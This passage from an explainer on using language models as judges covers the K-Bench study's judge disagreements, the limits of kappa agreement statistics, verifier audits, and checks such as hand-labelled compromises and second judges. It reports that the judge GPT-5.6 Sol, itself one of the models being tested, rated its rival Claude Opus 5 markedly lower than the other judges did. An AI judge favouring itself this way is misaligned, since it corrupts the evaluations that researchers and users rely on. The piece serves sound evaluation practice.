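Adding judges doesn't necessarily settle which verdict is right. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests that scientists had sent to K-Dense, the company that ran the study. Three judges read each of the 1,602 results, opened the files the model had produced, and decided whether the scientist would be satisfied without any follow-up. All three said yes for 19.2% of the results and no for 45.9%, and they split on the other 34.9%.

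GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three judges and approved 22.2% of the results, while Qwen3.8 Max approved 48.9%. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's approvals were unanimous, so at most about 3% of all results were ones that it approved and another judge rejected. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore the outvoted judge in between 51% and 68% of the split decisions, compared with a third if all three judges had been outvoted equally often.

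Nobody knows whether the strict judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was wrong, because the requests have no reference answers. A majority vote shows only which standard was more common on the panel, and two lenient judges will outvote a strict one even when the strict one has found a real fault. But GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't neutral, since it was one of the nine models under test and rated its closest rival, Claude Opus 5, 1.8 points out of ten lower than the other two judges did.

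Brueckner and colleagues found that the judges mostly agreed on how to rank the models but not on how good the results were. This is acceptable for a ranking but a problem for measuring how often outputs satisfy neither requirement, because that rate should be correct in absolute terms.

### What agreement figures measure

Evaluators often report how well judges agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two judges agree and $p_e$ the share expected if they gave their verdicts independently, at their usual rates, then

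$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Brueckner and colleagues' study, two judges picked at random would agree on 76.7% of the results. The judges approved 37.8% on average, so chance alone would give 53.0%. Kappa is therefore about 0.51. (With three judges and a shared average rate, this version is called Fleiss's kappa.)

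A high kappa shows that judges are consistent, but they can be consistently wrong, for example if they all pass outputs that only come close to meeting a requirement. Comparing a judge's scores with human scores is more informative, but the result still depends on which items the evaluator includes.

A judge can agree with people on most outputs and still be wrong about every compromise. Suppose a test has 1,000 outputs. The judge labels 450 clear passes and 450 clear failures correctly, but wrongly passes the other 100, which are all compromise outputs. The judge and people agree on 90% of the outputs. Chance agreement is 49.5%, so kappa is 0.80, which many evaluators would consider good.

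Kappa remains uninformative when the judge is tested only on compromise outputs. If people label all 100 outputs as failures and the judge labels 95 of them correctly, agreement and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0. For that group, the evaluator should report the share that the judge labelled correctly.

Vasileva's audits suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In the earlier version, a language model agreed with the verifiers on all 300 checks in a sample. The audit had found 5,733 discrepancies in 82,628 checks, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 21. The sample probably left out the discrepancies, or else the language model missed them. She later sampled failures that came close to passing. Among those involving sentence order, 33% to 59% were verifier errors, because the verifier had treated tables and lists as sentences. These samples had only 10 to 20 failures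 per batch, but they exposed a fault that the general sample hadn't, and she fixed it before the final analysis.

In ConInstruct, GPT-4o had 98% agreement with people on how a reply handled the conflict, but this doesn't show whether GPT-4o can recognise a compromise.

### Checks an evaluator should run

For each prompt meant to be solvable, the evaluator should keep one output that passes every check. This tests the verifiers as well as the prompt. For each contradictory prompt, the evaluator needs a proof of the conflict and an example showing that removing either contradictory requirement makes the prompt solvable. The evaluator should also try a blank reply and a single sentence, because both can satisfy some requirements trivially.

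**Hand-labelled compromises.** People should label a set of outputs that includes many compromises, such as emails that mix two tones, alongside similar outputs that fully meet one requirement. If a judge makes no mistakes on 100 compromises, its true error rate could still be about 3%. The labels also let the evaluator correct the measured rate. Suppose a judge detects a share $s$ of compromises and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other outputs. If it reports a compromise rate of $o$, the true rate is

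$$r=\frac{o-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s=80\%$, $f=5\%$ and $o=14\%$, the true rate is 12%. False flags matter more when compromises are rare. At a true rate of 2%, the same judge would flag 6.5% of outputs, and about three quarters of those flags would be false.

An evaluator can score an email separately from any note that accompanies it. The evaluator can run each verifier on the email with and without the note, and the verdict on the email shouldn't change. A judge can then score whether the note mentions the conflict and describes the email accurately.

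**A second judge** should come from a different developer, to reduce the chance that both judges share a bias. Brueckner and colleagues paid about 21 cents per assessment, so a second opinion is cheap compared with a person's time. A person should read the cases where the judges disagree, rather than leaving them to a majority vote. The person should also read a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, because otherwise no one would see the mistakes that both judges make.
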